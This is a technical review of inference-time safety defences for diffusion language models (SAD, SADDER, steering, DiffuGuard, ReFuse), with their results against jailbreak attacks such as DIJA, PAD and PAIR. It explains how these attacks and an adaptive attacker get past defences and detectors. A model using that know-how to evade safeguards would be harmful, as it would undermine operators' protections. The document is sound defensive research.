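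An operator who knew the unsafe prediction and the odds could therefore sample as if the developer had trained the model on safe texts alone. But the identity applies to each position separately. In the earlier example where only "x x" is harmful, $\beta$ is 1/3 and the safe probability of x is 1/3 at each position, so a sampler that fills both positions at once still writes "x x" one time in nine.

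The correction also works best when unsafe texts are rare, because it multiplies any error in the model's prediction by $1 + \beta$, which grows as unsafe texts become more common. If a third of the likely endings are unsafe, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.015. If an attack makes 90% of them unsafe, $\beta$ is 9 and the same error becomes 0.1. Yusuf, Jiang and Park write that retraining is the better remedy when the texts to avoid are about as numerous as the safe ones.

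### Estimating it from a few hundred texts

SAD estimates the unsafe prediction without an additional network. The operator collects a negation set of unsafe texts, with 500 to 1,000 recommended. At each step, SAD weights each text in the set by the probability that random blanking would have turned it into the current draft, then averages the texts position by position. Suppose the draft is "you are _" and the set contains "you are trash", "you are vermin" and "they are trash". The third text can't have produced this draft because it starts with "they", so its weight is zero. The unsafe prediction for the blank therefore gives "trash" and "vermin" a probability of one half each.

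This rule fails within a few steps if it is applied strictly, because the model is writing its own text and soon no reference agrees with all of it. Yusuf, Jiang and Park therefore give mismatches a small weight. They also divide each reference's log-score by its length, since otherwise the numbers become too small to use.

This keeps the estimate from collapsing but makes the weights much less selective. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a single mismatch cuts the weight of a three-token reference by 97%, a 30-token reference by 30%, and a 256-token reference by only 4%. For long references, the unsafe prediction is therefore close to a plain count of how often each word appears at each position in the negation set, whatever the model has written so far.

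The odds are even harder to estimate, because the exact value requires comparing the draft with every safe text, which is nearly the whole training set. SAD replaces $\beta$ with the average match between the draft and the references, multiplied by a strength $\eta$ that the operator chooses. When every position is blank, every reference fits perfectly and the result is about $\eta$. Once the model has filled a quarter of the positions, the result is about $0.04\,\eta$ if none of the written tokens match and $0.05\,\eta$ if a tenth of them do. The correction therefore depends mostly on how much the model has written, and hardly at all on how unsafe the text is. Yusuf, Jiang and Park acknowledge a related weakness. Their estimate can't distinguish a draft that resembles the unsafe texts from one that resembles everything, which they give as the reason operators must retune $\eta$ for each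 model and negation set.

The estimate also leaves out the user's prompt, so one negation set can serve every prompt, including unforeseen attacks. For the same reason, an openly malicious request does not strengthen the correction.

### Why SAD works with log-probabilities

With exact inputs, the safe prediction can't be negative, because the ordinary prediction already includes the unsafe texts' contribution and subtracting it leaves at least zero. In the two-token example, the first token has probability 0.8 in the unsafe texts and 0.4 under the model, so $\pi$ can be at most 0.5 and $\beta$ at most 1. An estimated $\beta$ can exceed that limit. At $\beta = 1.5$, the formula gives the two tokens values of −0.2 and 1.2, which add up to 1 but aren't valid probabilities.

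Yusuf, Jiang and Park therefore apply the correction to log-probabilities. With $p(w)$ for the model's probability of token $w$ and $u(w)$ for the unsafe prediction, the rule is

$$p_{\text{SAD}}(w) \propto p(w)\left(\frac{p(w)}{u(w)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

| $\beta$ | Subtracting probabilities | Using log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.21 and 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.00 and 1.00 | 0.10 and 0.90 |
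| 1.5 | −0.20 and 1.20 | 0.04 and 0.96 |

The results are always valid probabilities and move in the same direction as before, but they no longer satisfy the identity, even when the inputs are perfect. The new rule is classifier-free guidance with the label "unsafe" and a negative strength, except that the labelled prediction comes from reference texts instead of the network.

Dividing by $u(w)$ creates another difficulty, because most words in the vocabulary appear in no reference at a given position. To avoid dividing by zero, SAD mixes a tiny uniform share into $u$. Suppose the model gives two words equal probability, but the first appears at that position in one of 1,000 references and the second in none. With equally weighted references and $\beta = 1$, the rule makes the first word about 500,000 times less likely than the second. At $\beta = 0.04$, the factor is 1.7. A strong setting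 can therefore make a harmless word much less likely because of one chance appearance, which may partly explain why too much guidance disrupts generation.

SAD applies the correction only in the early steps, which were the first quarter in the main experiments. Earlier work on images had found that this kind of guidance damages the output unless it fades. In a masked model, early guidance can also influence more of the text because more of it is still blank. But the draft contains the least information at the start, so SAD's correction is strongest when its unsafe prediction reflects little more than how often each word appears in the unsafe examples.

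### "Provably safe"

In their ICML abstract, Yusuf, Jiang and Park describe SAD as steering text toward "provably safe regions of the text space". The proof covers only the identity, with an ideal denoiser, the exact unsafe prediction and the exact odds. SAD approximates all three, applies these approximations for only part of the run, and uses a different formula. In the paper's discussion, they say the practical method "is not a safety certificate", and they give no bound on how far it deviates from the exact version.

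Even the exact version would guarantee less than the phrase suggests, because "safe" in the theorem means anything outside the unsafe set, including harmful text that nobody put in the set.

### Toxic continuations

Yusuf, Jiang and Park tested SAD on toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. MDLM continued each opening for 1,024 tokens, and LLaDA Base did so for 256. The table shows the share of continuations that Llama-Guard labelled unsafe, with negation sets from three sources. ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written hate speech.

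| Negation set | MDLM | LLaDA Base |
|---|---|---|
| none (no guidance) | 38.4% | 19.8% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 32.6% | 14.8% |
| ToxiGen | 32.8% | 17.6% |
| BeaverTails | 33.4% | 16.0% |

SAD reduced unsafe output in all six cases, so it probably has a real but modest effect. Under the best setting, about 85% of MDLM's unsafe continuations and 75% of LLaDA's remained. The best results came from references in the same collection as the prompts, which Yusuf, Jiang and Park attribute to a closer match between the references and the kind of toxicity that the prompts provoke. They leave held-out reference sets to future work, so the ToxiGen and BeaverTails rows better indicate what an operator could expect on unfamiliar material. In those rows, LLaDA's unsafe output fell by two to four points instead of five.

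Among the hazard categories, defamation (false statements likely to harm a living person's reputation) changed the most, with MDLM's rate falling from 8.4% to 2.0%. This comparison uses the best configuration for each category, so a single setting may not achieve all the reductions.

In a smaller test with 100 prompts, 42% of MDLM's continuations were unsafe without guidance, 33% with SAD, 32% with Feynman–Kac steering using eight drafts, and 38% with best-of-8. This is too few prompts to distinguish SAD from Feynman–Kac steering, but SAD needs only one draft. The weak result for best-of-8 is surprising, since a good classifier should usually find a safe continuation among eight. The classifier that chose the drafts may have classified some continuations differently from Llama-Guard.

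Yusuf, Jiang and Park also varied the size of the negation set, on a different sample of prompts:

| References | MDLM | LLaDA Base |
|---|---|---|
| none (no guidance) | 37.8% | 20.8% |
| 100 | 34.8% | 18.6% |
| 500 | 33.0% | 14.6% |
| 1,000 | 31.2% | 14.6% |
| 5,000 | 32.8% | 16.2% |

SAD gets most of the benefit with 500 references. Yusuf, Jiang and Park attribute the decline at 5,000 to additional references taking weight away from the relevant ones, and suggest that near-duplicates may contribute. The decline is only 1.6 points for each model, so it could also be chance. Either way, collecting more examples of harm beyond 500 doesn't seem to make SAD much stronger.

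Small and moderate values of the strength $\eta$ lowered the unsafe rate, and values between 0.25 and 10 worked best. Beyond a point that depended on the model and the timing, the gains levelled off or reversed. Timing made the largest difference to the balance between safety and quality. Windows that began after the first quarter of the run had little effect on either, and long windows damaged the text without making it safer.

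SAD can also make a model less likely to reproduce its training data, which is a privacy risk. Yusuf, Jiang and Park fine-tuned MDLM on Wikipedia text and used training passages as the negation set. When they gave the model the first 90% of a passage, the overlap between its ending and the real one fell from 18.6% to 15.9% at best. In a test of exact recovery, they blanked a random 10% of each passage and allowed 10,000 attempts to restore it. The share of passages the model could recover at least half the time fell from 62.2% to 11.0%. With only 3% blanked, every passage remained recoverable, presumably because the surrounding text leaves few alternatives.

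### Correcting only the risky positions

SAD applies its correction to every blank, including those where nothing is wrong. In October 2026, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues proposed SADDER, which uses hidden states to choose the positions. They run the language model on sets of harmful and safe responses and average the hidden states of each set at one layer. Let $\bar h_{\text{harm}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{safe}}$ be the two averages, $m$ the point halfway between them, and $v$ the direction from safe to harmful, scaled to length 1. A position with hidden state $h$ gets the score

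$$s = (h - m)\cdot v,$$

which is positive exactly when $h$ lies nearer the harmful average. SADDER applies the SAD correction there and leaves every other position alone.

Suppose that, measured along $v$, harmful responses average 10 and safe ones 6, so the midpoint is 8. A position at 9 scores +1 and gets the correction, while a position at 7 scores −1 and keeps the model's own prediction. Without subtracting the midpoint, both positions would have positive scores, and the method would treat ordinary text as somewhat harmful.

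The gate is a very simple classifier. It needs labelled examples of harmful and safe responses but no training beyond taking averages. Because it uses the model's internal representation, it can in principle respond to the meaning of a passage, whereas SAD only matches words. But it doesn't determine how strong the correction should be. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues prove that the correction is exact at a position if its strength equals the odds that the position is unsafe. An on-off gate multiplied by one shared strength can only approximate that.

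To check whether SADDER's gate finds the right positions, the paper compares it with a control that corrects the same number of positions at random, using 600 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails. On LLaDA Base, the gate lowered the unsafe rate by 3.3 percentage points more than random choice on RealToxicityPrompts, but there was no clear difference on BeaverTails. On Dream, the gate was probably a little better on RealToxicityPrompts (by 2.7 points, with a confidence interval that just includes zero) and 3.4 points worse on BeaverTails. So the hidden states carry some information about where the risk is, but the gate doesn't use it reliably. Some of SADDER's effect may come from correcting fewer positions.

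Early in a run, hidden states mostly represent blanks, so they give the gate little useful information. One variant therefore uses ordinary SAD for the first eight of 32 steps and the gate for the next eight. The ranking of the variants on LLaDA's Base version depends on how much quality loss an operator will accept.

### Results on uniform-state models

Schiff and colleagues had argued that uniform-state models are easier to guide, but had no language experiments to support the claim. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues also tested SAD and SADDER on two such models, UDLM and Duo. They applied guidance at all 128 steps because no token is final in these models. The reference weights need less adjustment because random replacement can turn any token into any other, so a mismatch never has zero probability.

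The models continued 300 toxic openings, with five random seeds. On UDLM, SADDER cut the unsafe rate from 68.5% to 45.9%. Ordinary SAD reached 47.4% at its best, so most of the gain comes from SAD and the gate adds little to it. On Duo, ordinary SAD did better at every strength they tried:

| Strength $\eta$ | SAD on Duo | SADDER on Duo |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 43.4% | 47.2% |
| 150,000 | 41.1% | 43.6% |

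SADDER's continuations of harmless openings stayed closer to the real text, so the gate is still useful on Duo if quality matters more than a few extra points of safety.

The reduction of more than 20 points on UDLM is much larger than the five or six points that SAD achieved on MDLM and LLaDA. This fits the idea that revisable text is easier to guide, but the experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this. UDLM started from a much higher unsafe rate, guidance lasted for the whole run instead of a quarter of it, and the outputs were shorter. The guidance strengths were thousands of times those in the original paper, which confirms that $\eta$ has no common scale. Even after guidance, more than four in ten continuations were unsafe on both models.

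Choosing among several drafts gave less consistent results. On Duo, best-of-8 reached 33.1%, lower than SAD or SADDER, and on UDLM, choosing among drafts brought no improvement.

### Steering the hidden states

SADDER reads hidden states but changes only the predictions. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, by Lee and Han, describes a method that changes the hidden states. The current version of the paper differs considerably from the first and adds Ungsik Kim as an author.

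In the first version, Lee and Han took 5,763 prompts to which LLaDA had given harmful answers and paired each harmful answer with a refusal from a pool of 20. As in SADDER, the difference between the two average hidden states gives a harmful direction $v$. During the early steps, the method shifts the hidden states of the prompt and the blanks away from it:

$$h \leftarrow h - b\,(h \cdot v)\,v.$$

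With $b = 1$, this removes the hidden state's entire component along the harmful direction, and with $b = 0.5$ it removes half. Once the draft is complete, the method masks any token whose hidden state still has too large a component along $v$, and the model fills it in again. This repeats until no such tokens remain or the method reaches a set number of rounds.

The current version adjusts the steering to the apparent risk. At every step, it averages the hidden states of the tokens written so far, or of the blanks if there are none, and measures how far the average points in a harmful direction. Below a threshold, it changes nothing. Above the threshold, it adds a vector in a separate safe direction to the hidden states of the blanks, and the vector's length grows with the measurement up to a maximum. This should leave harmless answers mostly unchanged, whereas the fixed formula alters every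 hidden state that has any component along $v$.

Steering can't remove a harmful token that a masked model has already written, and Lee and Han found that such tokens tend to last. In successful attacks, 80% of risky tokens were still there after 32 steps and 72% after 96, compared with 64% and 60% in failed attacks. The difference suggests that lasting harmful tokens help an attack succeed, although most of them survived in failed attacks too.

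The classifier's single check after the first block is meant to deal with this problem. For LLaDA, an estimated risk of 12% is enough to trigger a rewrite. The system then blanks the whole block and 80% of the user's prompt, and the model fills in both while the steering continues. The prompt is included because its harmful wording would otherwise keep pulling the answer back toward harmful content. This assumes that a harmless request survives the loss of most of its words better than an attack does. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, the model may answer a question the user never asked.

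Yusuf, Shin and colleagues compared SADDER with an adaptation of the first version, so their results are weak evidence about the current one. The adapted method was also inconsistent, with an unsafe rate of 35.1% on Duo, well below SADDER's, but 63.5% on UDLM, close to the rate without guidance. Its results on Duo varied by 15.5 points depending on the layer used, compared with at most 2.2 points for SADDER at a given strength. An operator would have to search for a suitable layer in every new model, and would need trustworthy safety labels to tell whether the search had succeeded.

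### Randomness, audit and repair

*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tries to stop the sampler from discarding safe behaviour that the model has already learned. It uses neither reference texts nor a harmful direction.

Li and colleagues looked at LLaDA's predictions in the first few steps of answering a disguised harmful request. In one of the deeper layers, refusal words such as "sorry" and compliance words such as "Here" both had high probabilities, at different positions. The usual sampler keeps the tokens predicted with the most confidence, so a refusal word predicted with slightly less confidence is turned back into a blank and may never reappear. When they forced the first word to be "Sorry", attack success fell by 24.3 percentage points, and the drop was larger the earlier they did this.

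DiffuGuard therefore adds randomness to the choice of which tokens to keep. Each candidate gets the score

$$(1-\alpha)\,c + \alpha R,$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $R$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The weight $\alpha$ starts at a chosen value and falls steadily to zero over the run. Suppose "Here" has a confidence of 0.9, "sorry" has 0.6, and the sampler will keep only one of them. The usual rule always keeps "Here". With $\alpha = 0.3$, "sorry" wins 4.5% of the time. Halfway through the run $\alpha$ has dropped to 0.15, and "sorry" can no longer win. The later steps are therefore nearly the same as in ordinary sampling, which protects the quality of the text. Li and colleagues found that choosing entirely at random lowers attack success but makes the text worse.

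The random number contains no information about safety. It can just as easily cause the model to choose a harmful token that the usual rule would have rejected, so the method helps only if that rule is biased against refusals.

The other part of DiffuGuard audits and repairs the first block. Before generation, the system runs the model on the bare harmful request, without the wording that disguises it, and averages the hidden states. It does the same for the full prompt at the first step and measures the angle between the two averages. A large angle suggests that the disguise has changed how the model represents the request. If the angle exceeds a threshold, the system waits until the model has written the first block, blanks a random share of its tokens, and has the model fill each blank with a token other than the original.

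The audit needs the bare request, which researchers have when they build the attacks themselves. An operator would first have to extract it from whatever the user typed. The repair is less precise than the one in Lee and Han's first version because it blanks tokens at random instead of choosing the suspicious ones. Forbidding a token also doesn't stop the model from writing a synonym. In Li and colleagues' ablation, the randomness accounted for the modest gains on ordinary jailbreak prompts, while the audit and repair provided nearly all the protection against attacks designed for diffusion models.

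DiffuGuard depends on earlier safety training because it recovers refusals the model has already learned. On MMaDA, a diffusion model for text and images that resists jailbreaks poorly, it lowered the success rate of one set of jailbreak prompts only from 72.8% to 61.6%. Lee and Han's steering may have a similar limit, since the safe examples in the first version are all refusals, and a model that has never learned to refuse might not respond to steering toward refusal. SAD can work on a Base model with no refusal training, as the results on MDLM and LLaDA show, but it removed less than half of the unsafe text in those tests.

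## Robustness to adversarial prompts

Toxic openings from web text are a mild test because nobody wrote them to defeat a safeguard. Testing whether guidance holds up under attack requires prompts written to defeat it. Some attacks exploit a diffusion model's ability to fill gaps in any order; of these, researchers use DIJA and PAD most. Other attacks, such as rewording a request until the model accepts it, also work on autoregressive models.

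### SAD against DIJA and PAD

Yusuf, Jiang and Park tested SAD on harmful requests from WildJailbreak. They used 1,000 HarmBench samples as the negation set, applied the correction in roughly the first 30% of 64 steps, and judged the answers with the HarmBench classifier. They also tested two older defences that do not change the sampler. A self-reminder adds a safety instruction to the prompt, and a perplexity filter rejects prompts to which another language model assigns too low a probability. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

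| Attack and model | No defence | SAD | Self-reminder | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD, LLaDA Instruct | 45.6 | 29.6 | 15.6 | 41.3 |
| PAD, LLaDA-1.5 | 43.6 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 39.8 |
| PAD, Dream Instruct | 15.4 | 14.8 | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| DIJA, LLaDA Instruct | 59.5 | 57.4 | 60.8 | 12.2 |
| DIJA, LLaDA-1.5 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 64.4 | 14.3 |
| DIJA, Dream Instruct | 61.7 | 54.8 | 60.3 | 13.2 |

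On LLaDA-1.5, SAD cut PAD's success rate from 43.6% to 29.0%, but DIJA's only from 64.3% to 62.8%. DIJA's higher starting rate explains little of this difference. SAD roughly halved the odds that PAD succeeds, and halving DIJA's odds would have lowered its rate to about 47%. Yusuf, Jiang and Park suggest that SAD works best against attacks that depend on what the model commits to in the early steps.

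The simple defences did better than SAD. The reminder was more effective against PAD on all three models, and the filter was far more effective against DIJA. SAD can still help when added to the reminder, as it lowered PAD's success rate on LLaDA-1.5 from 10.8% to 7.2%. The filter isn't dependable, though. When Li and colleagues tried one on LLaDA, DIJA still succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 98.7% without it. They may have set a more lenient threshold.

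SAD's figures are also optimistic because they come from the best of the settings that Yusuf, Jiang and Park tried. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues later re-tested SAD on 100 HarmBench behaviours held out from tuning, this time with WildJailbreak texts as the negation set. PAD's success rate rose from 58.7% to 63.3% on LLaDA and from 51.7% to 52.7% on Dream. Those increases are within the noise, but a 16-point reduction like the earlier one on LLaDA should have been visible. The new prompts and negation set may explain why it disappeared. If so, SAD's protection depends on which unsafe texts the operator has collected.

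SADDER, the version that corrects only risky positions, did little better. Under DIJA, the attack success rates stayed within five points of those for the undefended models. Its one clear gain was against PAD on Dream, where the variant that begins with ordinary SAD lowered the attack success rate from 51.7% to 42.7%.

On WildJailbreak requests without either attack, SAD slightly lowered LLaDA-1.5's rate of harmful answers, from 5.2% to 3.2%, but cut the share of responses with a stock refusal phrase from 83.0% to 6.0%. Much of the drop in refusal phrases is probably a change of wording. In a similar test, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues gave LLaDA the unsafe questions from XSTest and guided it with the same SADDER variant. Only 53.5% of the answers opened with a stock refusal, but WildGuard counted 97.5% as refusals. On Dream, however, that variant raised the share of answers that WildGuard labelled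 harmful from 0.0% to 6.9%, so guidance can apparently weaken refusals that earlier training had put in place.

### The effect of general preference training

LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA Instruct after preference training, so comparing the two models' undefended results in the table also shows how much that training helped. DIJA succeeded slightly more often on LLaDA-1.5 than on LLaDA Instruct (64.3% against 59.5%), and PAD succeeded slightly less often (43.6% against 45.6%).

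Other researchers found equally small differences. Li and colleagues averaged over six sets of attacks and got 47.1% for LLaDA and 46.7% for LLaDA-1.5. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) averaged over nine sets of harmful prompts and got 63.3% for LLaDA and 61.1% for LLaDA-1.5. The absolute levels differ between papers, but each paper used the same prompts and judge for both models, and the results of all three agree.

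Preference training aimed at reducing harm, as tested by Jeung and colleagues, improved LLaDA's robustness to adversarial prompts much more than the preference training used for LLaDA-1.5. This is unsurprising, since LLaDA-1.5's developers apparently didn't choose their preference data for safety.

### Steering and rewriting

The current version of Lee and Han's method steers hidden states and rewrites the first block if a small classifier finds it unsafe. Lee, Han and Kim tested it against DIJA and two attacks that also work on autoregressive models, Prefix and PAP. Prefix puts a fixed adversarial text before the request, and PAP rewords the request to be more persuasive. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench requests in per cent, averaged over two judges, Llama-Guard-4 and gpt-oss-20B.

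| Attack | LLaDA, no defence | LLaDA, steering and rewriting | Dream, no defence | Dream, steering and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 51.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| PAP | 13.6 | 8.1 | 16.8 | 12.7 |
| DIJA | 86.4 | 64.1 | 46.5 | 44.5 |
| Average | 50.4 | 24.9 | 21.3 | 19.3 |

On LLaDA, the method halved the attacks' average success rate, mostly by stopping the Prefix attack, but DIJA still succeeded nearly two-thirds of the time. On Dream, the method changed little, and a self-reminder did better, with an average of 14.7%. On LLaDA, however, adding a self-reminder raised the Prefix attack's success rate from 32.7% to 63.7% on requests from another list, JailbreakBench.

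Lee, Han and Kim then removed one component at a time and tested the method against the DIJA attack on LLaDA, using JailbreakBench requests. The full method lowered the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 63.4%. Without the classifier, which normally triggers the rewrite, the rate was 84.0%, so steering alone seems to have had almost no effect. When the system rewrote the first block but left the prompt intact, the rate was 82.0%. Most of the protection therefore depends on blanking 80% of the prompt, which removes much of the attack along with the request.

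As the blanked share of the prompt rose from 60% to 100%, the attack success rate measured by Llama-Guard-4 fell from 77.9% to 26.5%. The paper attributes this test to Dream, but the figures fit its LLaDA results better. When the whole prompt is blank, the model no longer receives the attacker's request, so a harmless answer at that setting can't be credited to steering.

### DiffuGuard's results and the re-tests

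Li and colleagues report that DiffuGuard combined with a self-reminder lowered the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 14.7% across four models and six sets of attacks. DiffuGuard alone lowered it to 27.8%, and the reminder alone to about 33%.

Later papers used DiffuGuard as a baseline for their own methods. The next table gives attack success rates in per cent, without a defence and then with DiffuGuard.

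| Tested by | Judge | DIJA, LLaDA | DIJA, Dream | PAD, LLaDA | PAD, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | a language model | 98.7 → 51.9 | 99.2 → 6.9 | 93.7 → 59.6 | 99.2 → 31.2 |
| Yusuf, Jiang and Park | HarmBench classifier | 59.5 → 51.7 | 61.7 → 6.4 | 45.6 → 46.4 | 15.4 → 17.4 |
| Yusuf, Shin and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | 78.7 → 42.7 | 82.0 → 33.3 | 58.7 → 34.3 | 51.7 → 12.0 |
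| Yusuf, Shin and colleagues | Llama-Guard-3 | 82.0 → 81.7 | 80.7 → 84.0 | 75.7 → 73.7 | 64.0 → 70.0 |
| Lee, Han and Kim | average of two | 86.4 → 78.1 | 46.5 → 64.3 | – | – |
| Hazimeh and colleagues | WildGuard | 97.1 → 94.3 | 94.3 → 90.3 | 67.2 → 70.0 | 39.4 → 0.0 |

In several of these tests, DiffuGuard did worse than no defence. Yusuf, Jiang and Park found that it did worse against PAD on LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, though by two points at most. Lee, Han and Kim found a much larger effect on Dream. With JailbreakBench requests, DiffuGuard raised the average success rate of their three attacks from 18.5% to 42.2%, and that of the Prefix attack from 0% to 35.4%.

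Attack success rates without a defense vary almost as much. PAD succeeds against an unprotected Dream 15.4% of the time in one paper and 99.2% in another. The prompts, judges and sampling settings all differ, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the undefended rate from the same experiment.

Some of the variation probably comes from how each group set up DiffuGuard. The audit depends on how well the system can separate the bare harmful request from its disguise, and the repair can be allowed to change more or less of the text. When Yusuf, Shin and colleagues tested DIJA on Dream, the HarmBench rate was 33.3% with a version that could overwrite text supplied by the attacker and 69.3% with one that could change only the model's own words. The two versions also used different audit thresholds, but much of the benefit seems to come from erasing parts of the attack.

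### When the judges disagree

The 33.3% for Dream is also the figure on which the judges' results differ most. Llama-Guard labelled 84.0% of the same responses unsafe, and WildGuard labelled 98.3% harmful. Perplexity under GPT-2 rose from 11.4 to 537, which means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a random pick from 537 equally likely ones.

Such a response might be pieces of the attacker's text joined by unrelated words, dangerous-sounding vocabulary with no instructions, or a real harmful answer with damaged passages, from which a patient reader could still learn something. The HarmBench classifier rarely counts broken text as a completed harmful behaviour, while the other two judges seem to react to hazardous words anywhere in the response, including the attacker's part.

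Yusuf, Shin and colleagues ran the same version of DiffuGuard on the harmless half of XSTest, which contains no attacks or harmful requests. WildGuard labelled 14.3% of Dream's answers harmful, up from 2.2% without the defence, most likely because DiffuGuard garbles some answers and WildGuard misclassifies the garbled text. The 98.3% is therefore probably too high, and DiffuGuard may appear to make some attacks worse only because it garbled the answers.

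The lower attack success rate doesn't show that the model behaves safely, because a failed attack can end in a refusal, a harmless answer or gibberish, and the metric doesn't distinguish between them. Gibberish keeps dangerous information from the attacker, but it is a poor defence because a legitimate user whose prompt triggers the repair would get gibberish too.

The same doubt applies, in varying degrees, to every success rate for a method that alters the text. Yusuf, Jiang and Park's results for SAD under attack rely on the HarmBench classifier alone. Lee, Han and Kim average the rates from two judges, so 64% could mean that both judges found 64% or that one found 90% and the other 38%. Li and colleagues checked that DiffuGuard preserves Dream's and LLaDA's abilities, but they used ordinary benchmark questions, which don't show what the model writes when an attack triggers the repair.

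Even SADDER's gain against PAD on Dream is uncertain, because the HarmBench and Llama-Guard rates both fell by nine points but WildGuard's rose from 66.0% to 69.0%. By contrast, SAD and SADDER leave DIJA almost as effective as before by all three judges' measures, on both LLaDA and Dream.

### Guidance compared with refusal training

Against DIJA, the best refusal training looks much stronger than guidance. When models were trained with A2D to end the text wherever harm appears, DIJA succeeded 1.3% of the time on LLaDA and never on Dream. On HarmBench requests, DIJA's success rates were 64.1% and 44.5% with steering and rewriting, and 79.0% and 77.7% with SADDER.

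The comparison is somewhat informative because Jeung and colleagues also used HarmBench requests, and their undefended rates (82.9% and 84.4%) were close to those in the SADDER tests (78.7% and 82.0%). A weaker attack therefore probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 75 points. Different judges could explain part of it, though less than in DiffuGuard's case, because A2D stops the answer instead of scrambling it.

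Preference training is the method guidance would have to replace, and here the gap is much smaller. DIJA still succeeded against Jeung and colleagues' preference-trained models 45.0% of the time on LLaDA and 68.1% on Dream. Steering and rewriting did worse than preference training on LLaDA and better on Dream, where it started from a much lower undefended rate and reduced it by only two percentage points. DiffuGuard's results on Dream range from 6.4% to 90.3%, so some are better than preference training and some are worse. The studies' methods differ too much for these numbers to be used to rank guidance and preference training.

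None of these experiments compares guidance with refusal training on the same base model and harm data. Lee, Han and Kim discuss A2D, as do Hazimeh and colleagues, but they compare their methods with DiffuGuard and with defences that add text to the prompt. Jeung and colleagues mainly compare different kinds of training.

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to design. A research group could take LLaDA Instruct and a few thousand examples from BeaverTails, then train one copy of the model with A2D and another on preference pairs. The guidance methods would use the same examples as negation sets, contrast pairs and classifier data. The group would run the same attacks on every version, use several judges, and report the perplexity of the answers produced under attack. Adding guidance to the trained copies would show whether guidance and training protect against different attacks, which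 may matter more to an operator than which one works better.

### Detecting an attack before generation

An operator can also refuse a suspicious prompt before the model writes anything. To detect such prompts, the operator can use the hidden states that a diffusion model computes for the blank answer on its first pass. These states depend on the prompt and already contain some information about the answer to come. An autoregressive model has no states for words it hasn't reached.

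Hazimeh and colleagues use both sources in a detector called ReFuse. One linear classifier reads the average hidden state over the prompt, and another reads the average over the blanks. They trained both on 1,024 harmful and 1,024 harmless requests, none of the harmful ones disguised. If $p_P$ and $p_R$ are the two estimated probabilities of harm, the system refuses when

$$\lambda\,p_P + (1-\lambda)\,p_R \ge \tau,$$

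where the weight $\lambda$ and the threshold $\tau$ come from a validation set. Suppose both are 0.5. A disguised attack that scores 0.3 on the prompt and 0.9 on the blanks averages 0.6, so the system refuses it. A harmless question that scores 0.2 and 0.6 averages 0.4 and gets an answer, whereas a rule that refused whenever either score passed 0.5 would have blocked it.

The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The averages cover nine sets of prompts, including PAIR's reworded requests.

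| Model and attack | No defence | Prompt classifier | Blanks classifier | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, average | 63.3 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 3.3 |
| LLaDA, PAIR | 100.0 | 1.7 | 30.0 | 0.6 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 97.1 | 63.4 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Dream, average | 44.3 | 20.3 | 32.4 | 13.2 |
| Dream, DIJA | 94.3 | 79.4 | 44.0 | 22.9 |

The two classifiers miss different attacks. The prompt classifier catches nearly all of PAIR's rewordings but misses most DIJA prompts on LLaDA. The blanks classifier catches the DIJA prompts but misses PAIR's rewordings, so the combination is strong. Dream's average attack success rate stays higher mainly because of ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside a harmless-looking task and still succeeds 87.2% of the time.

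These results are easier to trust than those for rewriting methods because ReFuse returns a fixed refusal when it detects an attack, so garbled text can't produce the improvement. The classifiers kept working when Hazimeh and colleagues changed the answer length or the rule for choosing which blanks to fill. Classifiers trained on LLaDA also worked on LLaDA-1.5, where attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time on average, so general preference training seems to have left the model's internal signs of harm largely in place.

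ReFuse never changes a prediction and can't turn a bad answer into a better one, so it isn't a form of guidance. Like guidance, though, it keeps the weights fixed. An operator could run it before any of the guidance methods, which would then have to handle only the attacks it misses. ReFuse also strengthens the case for early detection, since the harm in many prompts can be detected before the model fills any blanks.

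### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks in the tests above weren't adapted to the defence. A real attacker who fails can try again, and one who knows how the defence works can target its weak points.

Hazimeh and colleagues ran the only experiment here that lets the attacker adapt to a run-time defence. They gave PAIR's rewording model the detector's score after each attempt, so it could learn which versions looked less suspicious. For 11.1% of harmful goals, the attacker found at least one rewording within nine rounds that passed ReFuse and produced a harmful answer. Ordinary PAIR had succeeded 0.6% of the time on LLaDA. Counting a goal as soon as any attempt succeeds raises the adaptive figure, but the rate was still rising with the number of rounds.

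A more capable attacker with access to the classifiers could compute gradients through them and search directly for prompts that evade them. Hazimeh and colleagues leave this to future work. The attacks used to test SAD, SADDER, DiffuGuard and steering were not adapted to those defenses, so the reported attack success rates probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

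## Costs in quality, refusals and computing

Most people who use a language model aren't attacking it, but a defence can still give them worse answers, slower answers or more refusals. The fourth premise of the argument for guidance is that these side effects are small. This holds best for SAD's running time and less well for text quality and refusals. Methods that remove much more unsafe text than SAD usually have larger side effects.

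### Fluency and generator runs

Yusuf, Shin and colleagues compared several methods on the same 600 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, with LLaDA's Base version continuing each opening for 32 tokens. They also used 600 harmless openings to test how each method affected ordinary text. The steering method is their adaptation of Lee and Han's first version.

| Method | Unsafe rate | Perplexity, toxic openings | Perplexity, harmless openings | Generator evaluations |
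|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 38.6% | 21.1 | 17.5 | 32 |
| SAD | 32.4% | 29.3 | 30.0 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 42.1 | 18.4 | 32 |
| Hidden-state steering | 22.4% | 225 | 21.6 | 62 |
| Best of 2 | 30.6% | 20.9 | 17.5 | 64 |
| Best of 8 | 19.0% | 20.5 | 19.5 | 256 |

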